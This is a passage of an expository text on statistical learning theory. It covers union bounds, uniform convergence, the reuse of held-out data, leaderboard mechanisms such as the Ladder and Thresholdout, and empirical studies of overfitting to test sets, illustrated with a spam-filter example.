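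For the three filters, the two-sided bound 2Z is 0.16, compared with 0.11 from the one-sided argument. If we add a fourth filter with a risk of 0.50 and an empirical risk of 0.62, ERM still chooses h₃ and the excess risk is still 0.05. The one-sided bound also stays at 0.11, because U and the sampling error of h* have not changed. But the new filter raises Z from 0.08 to 0.12, so the two-sided bound rises to 0.24.

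The two versions can differ by the maximum possible amount. Take the mailbox that receives only spam, where any particular email has probability zero, and now let H contain, for every finite list of emails, the filter that labels those emails genuine and everything else spam. Each filter is right about a new email with probability 1, so every risk is zero. The gap L(h) − L̂(h) is then never positive, and U = 0. But for any sample, H contains a filter that lists all the emails in it. That filter has an empirical risk of 1 and a true risk of 0, so V = 1. The two-sided argument therefore bounds the excess risk only by 2, which is vacuous, even though every filter in H has zero risk. The class that memorises spam gives the reverse, U = 1 and V = 0.

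Such extreme cases are rare in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues call bounding both sides for every predictor potentially wasteful, but add that the difference is only a small constant factor for bounds based on Rademacher complexity. The difference is much larger for some other methods, because it can be much easier to show that no predictor's empirical risk is far below its true risk than to show that none is far above it. One reason is that losses cannot be negative but can sometimes be very large, in which case a single example can raise the sample average a lot but cannot lower it by much.

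### Approximate minimisers

Training rarely finds the exact minimum of the empirical risk. For a class of any size, searching for it may take too long, and with some losses an infinite class has no exact minimiser. (With the right-or-wrong loss there always is one, because the empirical risk can only be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1.)

Suppose instead that the rule returns a filter whose empirical risk is at most τ above the lowest in the class. In the three-term identity, the difference in empirical risk is then at most τ instead of at most zero. The bound becomes

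L(ĥ) − L(h*) ≤ ε + τ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound on the generalisation gap doesn't change, since it doesn't require ĥ to minimise anything. A rule can therefore have a small gap and a large excess risk. For example, the bound L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + U still holds for a rule that returns the filter with the most mistakes on the sample, but its τ may be so large that the bound on its excess risk is useless.

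A larger τ weakens the guarantee, but it doesn't always make the selected predictor worse. If training stopped early and returned h₂ instead of h₃, τ would be 0.02 and the bound would rise from 0.11 to 0.13, but the actual excess risk would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

### What the bound loses by treating filters separately

The excess-risk bound adds a worst case for ĥ to a separate margin for h*, although the office scores both filters on the same emails. Van der Laan instead uses a single sampling error, that of the average difference between the two filters' losses. If the filters disagree on only 4% of emails, their losses are equal on the other 96%, so the difference has a standard deviation per email of at most √0.04 = 0.2. The loss of a single filter with a risk of 0.30 has a standard deviation of about 0.46. The difference in risk between two similar filters is therefore easier to estimate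 than either risk.

Taking a supremum over the whole class gives up this advantage, because the class includes filters that are very different from h*. Van der Laan calls this approach simple but loose. For classes that are not too large, it gives an excess risk bound of order 1/√n. An analysis that accounts for how close ĥ is to h* can give faster rates, sometimes close to 1/n, if filters with nearly the same risk as h* also have nearly the same losses.

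## Finite classes and the union bound

To complete the supremum argument, we still have to prove that U is small for most samples. If H is finite, this follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The events don't have to be independent, because adding their probabilities counts each sample once for every event it belongs to, so the sum can't be too small.

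### The theorem and its proof

Write |H| for the number of predictors in H. For losses in [0,1] and any ε > 0,

P( U ≥ ε ) ≤ |H| · exp(−2nε²).

1. Since H is finite, U is the largest of |H| gaps. So U ≥ ε exactly when at least one predictor has a gap of ε or more.
2. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum, over all h in H, of P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ).
3. Each h in the sum is a fixed predictor, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds its term by exp(−2nε²). There are |H| terms.

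The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each fixed hypothesis in H, not to ĥ, because ĥ depends on the sample. For each fixed hypothesis, the probability that its true risk exceeds its empirical risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one hypothesis in H is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Since ĥ is in H, the same bound holds for ĥ.

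Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in H,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

Solving for n instead shows that a margin of ε requires n ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / (2ε²) examples.

When the office chooses its filter from 1,000 candidates, the margin for 1,000 emails at δ = 0.05 is 0.070. If the chosen filter makes 60 mistakes on those emails, its risk is at most 0.130 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.099 for a filter fixed in advance.

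| Candidates | Margin at n = 1,000 | Emails needed for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 1,981 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.092 | 3,363 |
| 10⁹ | 0.109 | 4,744 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.342 | 46,651 |

The required number of emails grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, because Hoeffding's bound falls exponentially in n and a modest increase in n offsets a much larger factor in front of the exponential. For a margin of 0.05, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 460 emails.

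Ngo (2011), in *Inconsistent Hypothesis Model and the Uniform Convergence Theorem*, proves the two-sided version, which replaces |H| by 2|H| and raises the margin for 1,000 candidates from 0.070 to 0.073. Ngo also points out that adding filters can lower the risk of the best one but raises the margin. With 1,000 emails, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds 0.021 to the margin, so the bound on the chosen filter's risk improves only if the lowest empirical risk falls by more than that.

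To bound the excess risk of ERM, Sutherland divides δ equally among |H| + 1 events, one for each predictor's gap and one for the sampling error of h*. The resulting bound is √( 2 ln((|H|+1)/δ) / n ), which is 0.141 for 1,000 filters and 1,000 emails. Assigning half of δ to U and half to the sampling error of h*, as in the earlier derivation, gives 0.073 + 0.043 = 0.116. The equal division is simpler, but it leaves only about a thousandth of δ for the sampling error of h*, even though that error involves just one predictor.

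### Independent predictors and near-duplicates

The sum in step 2 overstates the probability only when several filters have large gaps on the same sample, which is rare if the filters' mistakes are independent. *Chernoff-Hoeffding Inequality and Applications* (2012) compares the union bound with the exact calculation for independent events. For a total chance of failure δ, the union bound allows each of t events a probability of δ/t, while the exact calculation allows ln(1/(1 − δ))/t. For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 filters, these probabilities are 0.0000500 and 0.0000513.

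*Decoupling Maximal Inequalities* (Kontorovich, 2023) shows that for any independent events, the union bound (capped at 1) is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58 times the true probability that at least one of them occurs. A step in another of Kontorovich's proofs implies a factor of at most 2 if the events are only pairwise independent. The margin depends on the logarithm of the probability, so even a factor of 2 changes it by only about 0.0025 for 1,000 filters and 1,000 emails.

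For the thousand guessing filters, U is at most about 0.061 on 95% of samples, compared with the bound of 0.070. Almost all of the difference comes from slack in Hoeffding's inequality, and only about 0.0001 comes from the union bound.

The union bound is much looser when the hypotheses are near-duplicates. For a thousand copies of one filter, a margin of 0.039 would be enough, but the theorem still gives 0.070 because the union bound overstates the probability of a large deviation a thousandfold.

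Sutherland observes that every class used in practice is finite, because a computer stores each predictor in a limited number of bits. The theorem therefore applies to a neural network that takes up 100 megabytes, but guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.2 with a probability of only 50% would require about 28 billion examples. Even the office's word-weight filters, with 5,000 weights and a threshold stored as 32-bit numbers, would need about 22 million emails for a margin of 0.05. Large classes usually contain many near-duplicates, such as two filters that differ by 0.00001 in one weight and label almost every email the same way, but the union bound treats them as unrelated.

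Grouping similar filters can reduce the waste. Suppose a program gives each email a spam score from 0 to 1, the scores have a continuous distribution, and each filter flags the emails that score above its threshold. There are a million thresholds, so the margin for 1,000 emails is 0.092. *Uniform Convergence*, a set of lecture slides, covers such a class with a few representatives:

1. Divide the thresholds into 200 groups, so that the filters in each group disagree on at most 0.5% of mail.
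2. For each group, define a stand-in loss. It is 0 on the emails that the group disagrees about and equals the filters' common loss on all others.
3. The stand-in's average on the sample is never higher than that of any filter in its group, and its expected value is at most 0.005 lower.
4. Apply the theorem to the 200 stand-ins, which gives a margin of 0.064, and add 0.005.

The total is 0.069, and it would be the same for a billion thresholds. The office only needs to know that such groups exist, not where their boundaries are.

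For some losses, searching over thresholds does not widen the margin. Suppose the loss is 1 if a filter flags a genuine email, and all the sample emails are genuine. A filter's risk is then the probability that a score exceeds its threshold. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses to build confidence bands, gives a two-sided margin of √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) for every threshold at once. With 1,000 emails and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.043, the same as for one fixed filter. The two-sided union bound over a million thresholds gives 0.094.

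The proof in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) follows the fraction of scores below the threshold as the threshold moves. It uses this fraction to build a nonnegative random process whose mean stays at 1, and a standard inequality limits the chance that such a process ever becomes large. The number of thresholds doesn't appear in the argument.

The benefit of overlap is hard to determine in general. Blanchard, Cohen and Kontorovich (2024), in *Correlated Binomial Process*, construct two infinite sequences of right-or-wrong losses. Corresponding losses have the same risk in both sequences, and corresponding pairs have the same probability of both being wrong. As n grows, the expected two-sided deviation tends to 0 for one sequence and to 1/2 for the other. So for infinite classes, each filter's risk and how often each pair errs together don't determine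 whether the uniform deviation shrinks.

### Weights fixed in advance

The theorem divides δ equally among the predictors, but the union bound works with any division. Before seeing the sample, give each h a weight p(h) ≥ 0 so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δ · p(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives each predictor its own margin, and the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every h with a positive weight,

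L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ( ln(1/p(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original theorem.

Suppose the office has a million filters and expects the built-in one to do well. It gives that filter a weight of 1/2 and divides the other 1/2 equally among the rest. With 1,000 emails, the built-in filter's margin falls from 0.092 under equal weights to 0.043. The margin of the others rises only to 0.094, because halving a weight adds just ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logarithm under the square root.

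The filter with the fewest mistakes may then no longer be the best choice. If the built-in filter makes 70 mistakes and the best of the others makes 40, the bounds on their risks are 0.113 and 0.134, so an office that wants the lowest guaranteed risk would keep the built-in filter.

The bound holds even if the office's expectations are wrong, though the filter it chooses will then have a larger margin. The office can't set the weights after seeing the results. If it gave the winner a weight of 1 at that point, it would get the margin for a single fixed filter, which almost always fails for the best of the thousand guessing filters.

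Weights also allow countably infinite classes, whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for the k-th filter add up to 1. The 1,000th filter then has a margin of 0.092, about the same as each of a million filters with equal weights.

Such a class may have no single useful margin. In an infinite list of guessing filters, with probability 1 some filter is right about all 1,000 sample emails, so U = 0.5. The weighted bound still holds, because the first such filter typically appears at around position 2¹⁰⁰⁰, where the margin is about 0.83. A margin that large is useless. Blanchard and colleagues describe exactly when a single margin works for an infinite list of filters whose mistakes are independent. If the risks are at most 1/2 and decrease towards zero, the expected deviation tends to zero only if the k-th risk falls at least as fast as some negative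 power of k.

### Filters with no mistakes on the sample

The smaller bound for a fixed filter that makes no mistakes on the sample extends to a chosen one. Consider a filter whose risk is greater than ε. Its chance of having zero loss on one email is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of having zero loss on all n independent emails is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. By the union bound,

P( some h in H has L(h) > ε and L̂(h) = 0 ) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H| exp(−nε).

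So with probability at least 1 − δ, every filter in H with zero empirical risk has risk at most ln(|H|/δ)/n. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 emails and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0099, compared with 0.070 from the general theorem. Halving it takes twice as much data instead of four times as much.

The improvement is large because a bad filter rarely gets a perfect score. A filter with a risk of 0.07 has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³² of making no mistakes on 1,000 emails, while Hoeffding's inequality shows only that the chance of a gap of 0.07 is at most 6 × 10⁻⁵.

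*Uniform Convergence* illustrates the realisable case, in which some member of the class is always right. Suppose each email has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a link, and each filter flags an email as spam if it has every feature on a given list. There are 2²⁰ lists, about a million. The learner starts with all 20 features and removes any that a spam email in the sample lacks. If the true rule is one of these lists, the resulting filter makes no mistakes on the sample. In this case, 338 emails are enough for a risk of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, while the general theorem requires 3,372.

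A perfect filter need not exist for the bound to hold, but a single mistake on the sample makes it inapplicable. The slides also give a bound that depends on the risk itself. With K = ln(|H|/δ)/n, solving it for L(h) gives

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + K + √( K² + 2K·L̂(h) ).

| Mistakes on 1,000 emails | Bound from the general theorem | Bound that depends on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
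| 60 | 0.130 | 0.106 |
| 300 | 0.370 | 0.388 |

For 1,000 candidates, the second bound is tighter up to about 180 mistakes. With no mistakes, it is twice the 0.0099 that the direct argument gives.

### What misleading samples have in common

The theorem bounds how often a sample misleads, but not what misleading samples look like. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, examines this using an exact formula. Take an event such as U ≥ ε and consider only the samples on which it happens. Let ω be the distribution of a single email drawn from one of these samples. Then

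−ln P(event) = n · KL(ω, D) + T.

KL(ω, D) is the relative entropy, which measures how far ω is from the data distribution D and is zero only if they are the same. T measures the dependence among the n emails in these samples and is zero only if they are independent. The left-hand side is called the exponent of the event and is larger for rarer events. The formula divides the exponent into a part due to a shift in the typical email and a part due to dependence among emails.

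A small example shows both extremes. Suppose the label of each of 10 emails is a fair coin toss, and H contains two filters, one that calls everything spam and one that calls everything genuine.

- **The first filter makes no mistakes.** This has probability 1/1,024, so the exponent is 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9. Every email in such a sample is spam, whereas only half of ordinary mail is. The emails are still independent, so the whole exponent is shift.
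- **At least one filter makes no mistakes.** This happens when all 10 labels are the same, which has probability 1/512, so the exponent is 9 ln 2 ≈ 6.2. Half of these samples are all spam and half are all genuine, so a typical email has the same distribution as ordinary mail and the shift is zero. But any one label determines the other nine, so the whole exponent is dependence.

The two exponents differ by ln 2, which is ln|H|. The union bound is exact here because the two filters can't both be perfect.

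The same happens for the class of all labellings of any number of equally common kinds of email, if the labels are still coin tosses. Swapping two kinds, or flipping the labels within one kind, changes neither the data distribution nor the class as a whole, so it turns misleading samples into equally likely misleading samples. The distribution of a typical email in these samples must therefore be unchanged by all such swaps and flips, and only the original distribution is. This means that misleading samples contain no excess of any kind of email or label on average. They differ from other samples in that emails of the same kind tend to share a label more often than expected.

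Balsubramani also calculates cases without this perfect symmetry. In an example with three kinds of email, where the label is related to the kind, dependence still makes up at least 95% of the exponent of a large U for the class of all eight labellings, compared with 20 to 32% for one fixed labelling. Another example uses measurements of 150 iris flowers and the 27 ways of assigning a species to each of three petal-length groups. Dependence accounts for 90 to 99% of the exponent for the whole class and 16 to 33% for the best single assignment.

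These calculations use very small classes and at most 24 examples. Balsubramani traces the formula to a 1984 paper by Csiszár. The office can't use it to get a smaller margin, because computing its terms requires knowing the data distribution. The formula does show that selection does not always mislead because the sample happens to contain too many emails that suit one particular filter. That explanation is accurate for a filter fixed in advance that makes no mistakes, but not for the class of all labellings, even when the union bound gives the right probability.

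### Choosing a threshold from a grid

A recent application of the union bound is to conformal risk control, which tunes a threshold on a calibration sample so that the expected loss on the next example is at most a target α. In object detection, for example, the threshold determines which of a model's detections to report. The standard guarantee assumes that moving the threshold in one direction never increases the loss on any example. This assumption fails if the loss penalises both missed objects and long lists of detections.

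Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, treat a grid of m thresholds as a finite class. Their selection rule takes the first threshold whose empirical risk, after a small correction, is at most α. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the expected two-sided deviation over the grid, so the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2m) ) ),

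provided the last threshold has a risk of at most α. For 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples, this is 0.056. Doubling the grid raises it only to 0.061, and increasing the sample to 10,000 examples lowers it to 0.018 for the original grid. To bring the expected loss back to α, the rule can aim for α minus this amount, if the last threshold's risk is also below the reduced target.

They also prove that the order √(ln m / n) is unavoidable for this rule in the worst case. In their example, the last threshold has a risk of exactly α, all the others have slightly higher risks, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. With many thresholds, one whose risk is above α is likely to look acceptable by chance, and the rule stops there. In practice, the losses at different thresholds are usually much more correlated. If the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, a grouping argument like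 the one for spam scores bounds the excess independently of m. If the loss never increases along the grid and the last threshold always has a loss of at most α, there is no excess.

Aldirawi and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, using 200 thresholds, 2,500 calibration images and a target risk of 0.33. Over 3,000 random splits, the unadjusted rule had an average test risk close to the target and exceeded it on about 48% of splits. The adjusted rule exceeded the target on about 1% of splits, but returned 8.7 objects per image, compared with 5.1 for the unadjusted rule.

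The method guarantees only an average close to the target, so the unadjusted rule appears to have had little selection bias to correct. This is probably because neighbouring thresholds give nearly the same set of reported objects. The guarantee for the adjusted rule probably doesn't apply to this experiment either, because the formula's correction of about 0.037 lowers the target to about 0.29, below the last threshold's measured risk of about 0.32.

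## Which predictors the class must include when data are reused

The union bound is valid only if the sample had no influence on which predictors belong to H. People often decide what to try while looking at the data, and H must then include more predictors than the ones they tried.

### A class with one member

Suppose the office picks the best of 1,000 filters on 1,000 emails and then declares that H contains only the winner. A class with one member has ln|H| = 0, so the margin would fall from 0.070 to 0.039. The smaller margin isn't valid, because this amounts to giving the winner a weight of 1 after seeing the results. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that many students choose this class when they first study learning theory.

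The argument fails because the class {ĥ} depends on the sample. To repair it, we have to take the union of all the classes the office might have declared. Any of the 1,000 filters could have won, so the union contains all of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues give a less obvious version of the same mistake. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. We observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. In arithmetic modulo 19, there are 19⁴ = 130,321 polynomials of degree at most three, including x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which fits all three observations. After finding this polynomial, we could fix the first two coefficients at 1 and −4 and let only the other two vary. The resulting class has 361 members, as many as the class of straight lines, and contains a perfect fit.

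We can't use the bound for the small class, which contains only the polynomials with our two chosen leading coefficients, because we chose those coefficients using the data. Other observations could have led us to any of 361 pairs of leading coefficients, and the 361 corresponding classes together contain all 130,321 polynomials, so the correct bound is the one for the full class. If we had fixed the same two coefficients before seeing any data, the small class would have been as valid as the class of straight lines, though it would probably have fitted badly.

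### Predictors that nobody tried

The class must contain every predictor that the selection rule could return, including those it would return only if the sample had been different.

Suppose a developer tests a filter on 1,000 emails, then adds a rule about links if it does well or a rule about attachments if it does badly. The developer tests the new filter on the same emails and keeps revising it according to the results until there have been ten tests. Although the developer builds only ten filters, the class must include every filter that could have been built. There is one possible first filter, two possible second filters, four possible third filters, and so on up to 512 possible tenth filters, for a total of 1,023. The margin is therefore 0.070, compared with 0.051 for ten filters fixed in advance.

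The other 1,013 filters count because the 95% probability in the bound is taken over all the samples that could have been drawn, and the developer would have built those filters after seeing some of the other samples. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call this an implicit and potentially very large multiple comparisons problem, and they borrow the name "garden of forking paths" from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

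They also point out that adaptive choice does no harm if the sample is large enough to control the gap of every function in some class and the analyst stays within that class. The analyst may then try the functions in any order and react to every result. So if the developer had written down all 1,023 filters beforehand and had a sample large enough for all of them, the ten tests would need no correction.

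### Choosing among models with a validation set

The most common use of a finite class in machine learning is a validation set, which is labelled data held out of training and used to choose among trained models. Suppose the office trains 20 models, with different architectures and settings, on one set of emails, and then compares them on 1,000 others. The validation emails had no influence on the 20 models, so the argument for a fresh test set applies to each of them. The class has 20 members, and with 95% confidence the risk of the chosen model is at most its validation error plus

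√( ln(20/0.05) / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.055.

Choosing among k models adds ln k to the logarithm under the square root. Early stopping is counted the same way. If training saves 100 versions of a model and the office keeps the one with the lowest validation error, the class has 100 members and the margin is 0.062. But many training programs lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when the validation error stops improving. Later versions then depend on the validation emails, so 100 is no longer the right count. Retraining the chosen model on the training and validation emails together also produces a model outside the class, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

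Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that correcting for many tests is easy if the set of tested models is known and independent of the held-out data. The correction is not valid when the choice of models depends on earlier results from those data, as it usually does when people tune a model's settings by hand or enter a competition.

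### A majority vote that learns the test labels

Suppose the labels of 10,000 emails are fair coin tosses, so no classifier can be right more than half the time on new mail. Before seeing the labels, we build 1,000 classifiers that also label emails at random. We submit each one and learn its score, the fraction of the 10,000 labels it gets right. If a classifier scores under 50%, we flip all its answers. Our final submission is the majority vote of the 1,000 resulting classifiers.

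1. The score of a random classifier has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. After the flips every score is at least 50%, and the average is about 50.4%.
2. On a typical email, each classifier is therefore right with probability 0.504. Among 1,000 votes, the right answers outnumber the wrong ones by 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 32.
3. An advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation puts the majority on the right side for about 60% of the emails.

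The vote is right half the time on new emails, so its gap is about 0.10. We submitted 1,001 predictors in all, and a union bound over them gives a margin of 0.022, which would limit scores to 52.2%. The best of the 1,000 random classifiers scores only about 51.7%, which is within that limit. The vote exceeds the limit because we used the labels to choose which classifiers to flip.

The correct class contains every vote that we could have submitted. There is one for each pattern of flips, so it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members, and the margin is

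√( (1000 ln 2 + ln 20) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.187.

This margin is valid and less than twice the actual gap. For k classifiers and n labels, with k well below n, the gap of the vote is about 0.32√(k/n), while the margin is about 0.59√(k/n). Counting the patterns therefore gives the right dependence on k and n. The number of examples has to grow only with ln k for predictors fixed in advance, but in proportion to k if a site publishes exact scores to people who react to them.

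In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) used a vote like this to attack leaderboards, but discarded the low-scoring classifiers instead of flipping them. They proved that the bias is of order √(k/n). Rounding the scores prevents it only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, published scores to five decimal places, which would stop the attack only with more than 10¹⁰ labels.

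People can produce a similar result without meaning to. In an experiment from *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, the labels were again coin tosses, and each of 10,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes. The analyst picked the attributes most correlated with the label on a training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign on the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

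### Releasing less information about the held-out data

We can bound the number of models a competitor might submit even though we can't list them. With the training data fixed, a deterministic competitor's next model is a function of the feedback so far, so if that feedback can be written in b bits, at most 2ᵇ different models can follow. As *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* explains, the competitor's way of reacting must be fixed before the sample is drawn, but nobody needs to know what it is. In the voting example, the feedback on each classifier affected the vote through only one bit (flip or don't flip), so 1,000 bits gave 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible votes.

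Blum and Hardt's Ladder reduces the number of bits needed to describe the feedback. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the best published score by more than a fixed step η, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The loss lies in [0,1], so there can be at most about 1/η improvements. The feedback is determined by which submissions improved and what their published scores were, which takes at most (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits to record for k submissions. A union bound over the classifiers that could be submitted in response to each possible sequence of feedback completes the proof.

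A small η makes the published score more precise but allows more improvements, which enlarges the class. The best choice of η gives an error of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can do better than order √(ln k / n), even for classifiers fixed in advance. Hardt narrowed the gap between these bounds in *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) with a randomised version whose error is of order 1/n^0.4.

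A simpler variant reports only whether a submission beat the best so far. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) bounds the gap of the model that makes the j-th improvement by counting the possible positions of the earlier improvements. If we allow 1,000 submissions on the 10,000 coin-toss labels and stop after 20 improvements, its formula gives a two-sided margin of at most 0.070 for the leading model at every stage, compared with 0.187 for the vote. The vote also becomes much weaker, because on average only seven or eight of 1,000 random classifiers submitted in turn beat all their predecessors, and the competitor learns very little about the others.

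Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can give accurate scores to many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers. The Ladder avoids this limit by guaranteeing an accurate score only for the best submission so far, so competitors don't learn exactly how their unsuccessful submissions did. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore the submissions to a Kaggle competition, however, the rankings of the 1,785 submissions hardly changed.

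The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues does give an answer for every model. The analyst has free access to a training set but can reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The analyst submits a predictor, and the algorithm computes its average loss on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
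3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average plus noise, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

To keep all m answers within τ of the truth with probability 1 − δ, the held-out set needs on the order of √B · ln(m/δ)/τ² examples, up to a further logarithmic factor. Without the factor √B, this is the size needed for m predictors fixed in advance. The required size therefore depends mainly on how many predictors overfit the training set, and the analyst can check an enormous number of others.

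The proof uses differential privacy, a condition on randomised algorithms originally designed to protect personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing any one example in the data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. Anything an analyst computes from private answers is equally private, so the guarantee holds however the analyst reacts to them. If the whole process is ε-differentially private and outputs a predictor, the probability that the predictor's measured and true averages differ by more than ε is at most 6 exp(−ε²n), which is not much weaker than Hoeffding's inequality.

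In the experiment with 10,000 random attributes, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the held-out set. When 20 of the attributes carried some information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The theorem doesn't cover these runs, because Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and tolerance than the proof needs, and a different kind of noise.

### The mutual-information bound

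Counting treats every predictor that could be returned as equally important, even one that the rule returns on one sample in a million. Mutual information measures how much the choice actually depends on the sample. I(ĥ; S) is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of ĥ and the sample S and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero if the rule ignores the sample. For losses in [0,1],

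E[ L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) ] ≤ √( I(ĥ; S) / (2n) ).

According to *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018), Russo and Zou (2016) proved a bound of this kind for finite classes, using the mutual information between ĥ and the list of empirical risks. Xu and Raginsky (2017) extended Russo and Zou's approach to the form above in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

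1. If ĥ were independent of S, the step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality that bounds the mean of an exponential would apply. For any λ > 0, the mean of exp(λ × gap) would be at most exp(λ²/(8n)).
2. A standard inequality (due to Donsker and Varadhan) limits how much an average can change when we replace the independent pair by the real one. It gives λ · E[gap] ≤ I(ĥ; S) + λ²/(8n).
3. Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(8n · I(ĥ; S)) gives the bound.

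The mutual information is at most ln|H|, so the expected gap for a finite class is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)), which is the union-bound margin without the δ term. The mutual information can be much smaller than ln|H|. Suppose the office keeps its built-in filter on 99% of samples and picks one of a million alternatives on the other 1%. The mutual information is then at most 0.19, and for 1,000 emails the bound on the expected gap is 0.010, whereas using ln|H| gives 0.083.

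In the voting example the gain is almost zero, because the labels determine nearly 1,000 independent flips, so the mutual information is close to 1000 ln 2. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) instead uses the information that ĥ carries about each example separately, which is smaller. For the vote, this lowers the bound from 0.186 to about 0.13, closer to the true gap of 0.10.

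These bounds control only the average over samples. An expected gap of 0.01 can come from a gap of 1 on one sample in a hundred, and samples on which a filter looks worse than it is can offset those on which it looks better. A high-probability guarantee needs a separate argument, such as the PAC-Bayesian bounds that *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) derives in the same framework. The mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution, so the office usually can't compute it and has to bound it, often by counting bits again.

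### How much test-set reuse has hurt in practice

Two studies from 2019 found little sign that years of tuning models against the same public test sets had badly inflated published scores, as the voting example suggests it could. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), but the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. If adaptation to the old test sets had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they had more opportunity to adapt. The more likely cause is a small difference between the old and new images.

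Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They compared the public rankings, which competitors could see and react to, with final rankings on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Several explanations are compatible with this. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. Mania and colleagues (2019) argue that successive models make similar mistakes, so the class consists largely of near-duplicates. A test set with many possible labels, such as ImageNet with its 1,000, is also harder to overfit. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that with m labels the worst possible bias falls by a factor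 of roughly √m, as long as the number of submissions is not too large.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed many searches over training settings. Overfitting to the validation scores was common and usually mild, but it was sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. For each of 40 combinations of model and task, they tried 30 random settings in each of 30 runs, and compared the setting that was best on a validation set with the one that was best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 combinations, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The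 top model never changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but when only one model was, it overtook a competitor in 18 of the 40 cases.

The small effect is consistent with the theory. Random search picks its settings without looking at earlier scores, so the class has 30 members and the union bound applies. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people or programs that learn from each score, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge.

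Bertran and colleagues had AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus, improve models on eight datasets by trying changes and looking at validation scores. The validation scores stayed close to the scores on data that the agents never saw. When the agents were told only whether each attempt was an improvement, the results were at least as good, and on the five classification datasets the theoretical margins were 0.6 to 2.5 points, while the actual gaps were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

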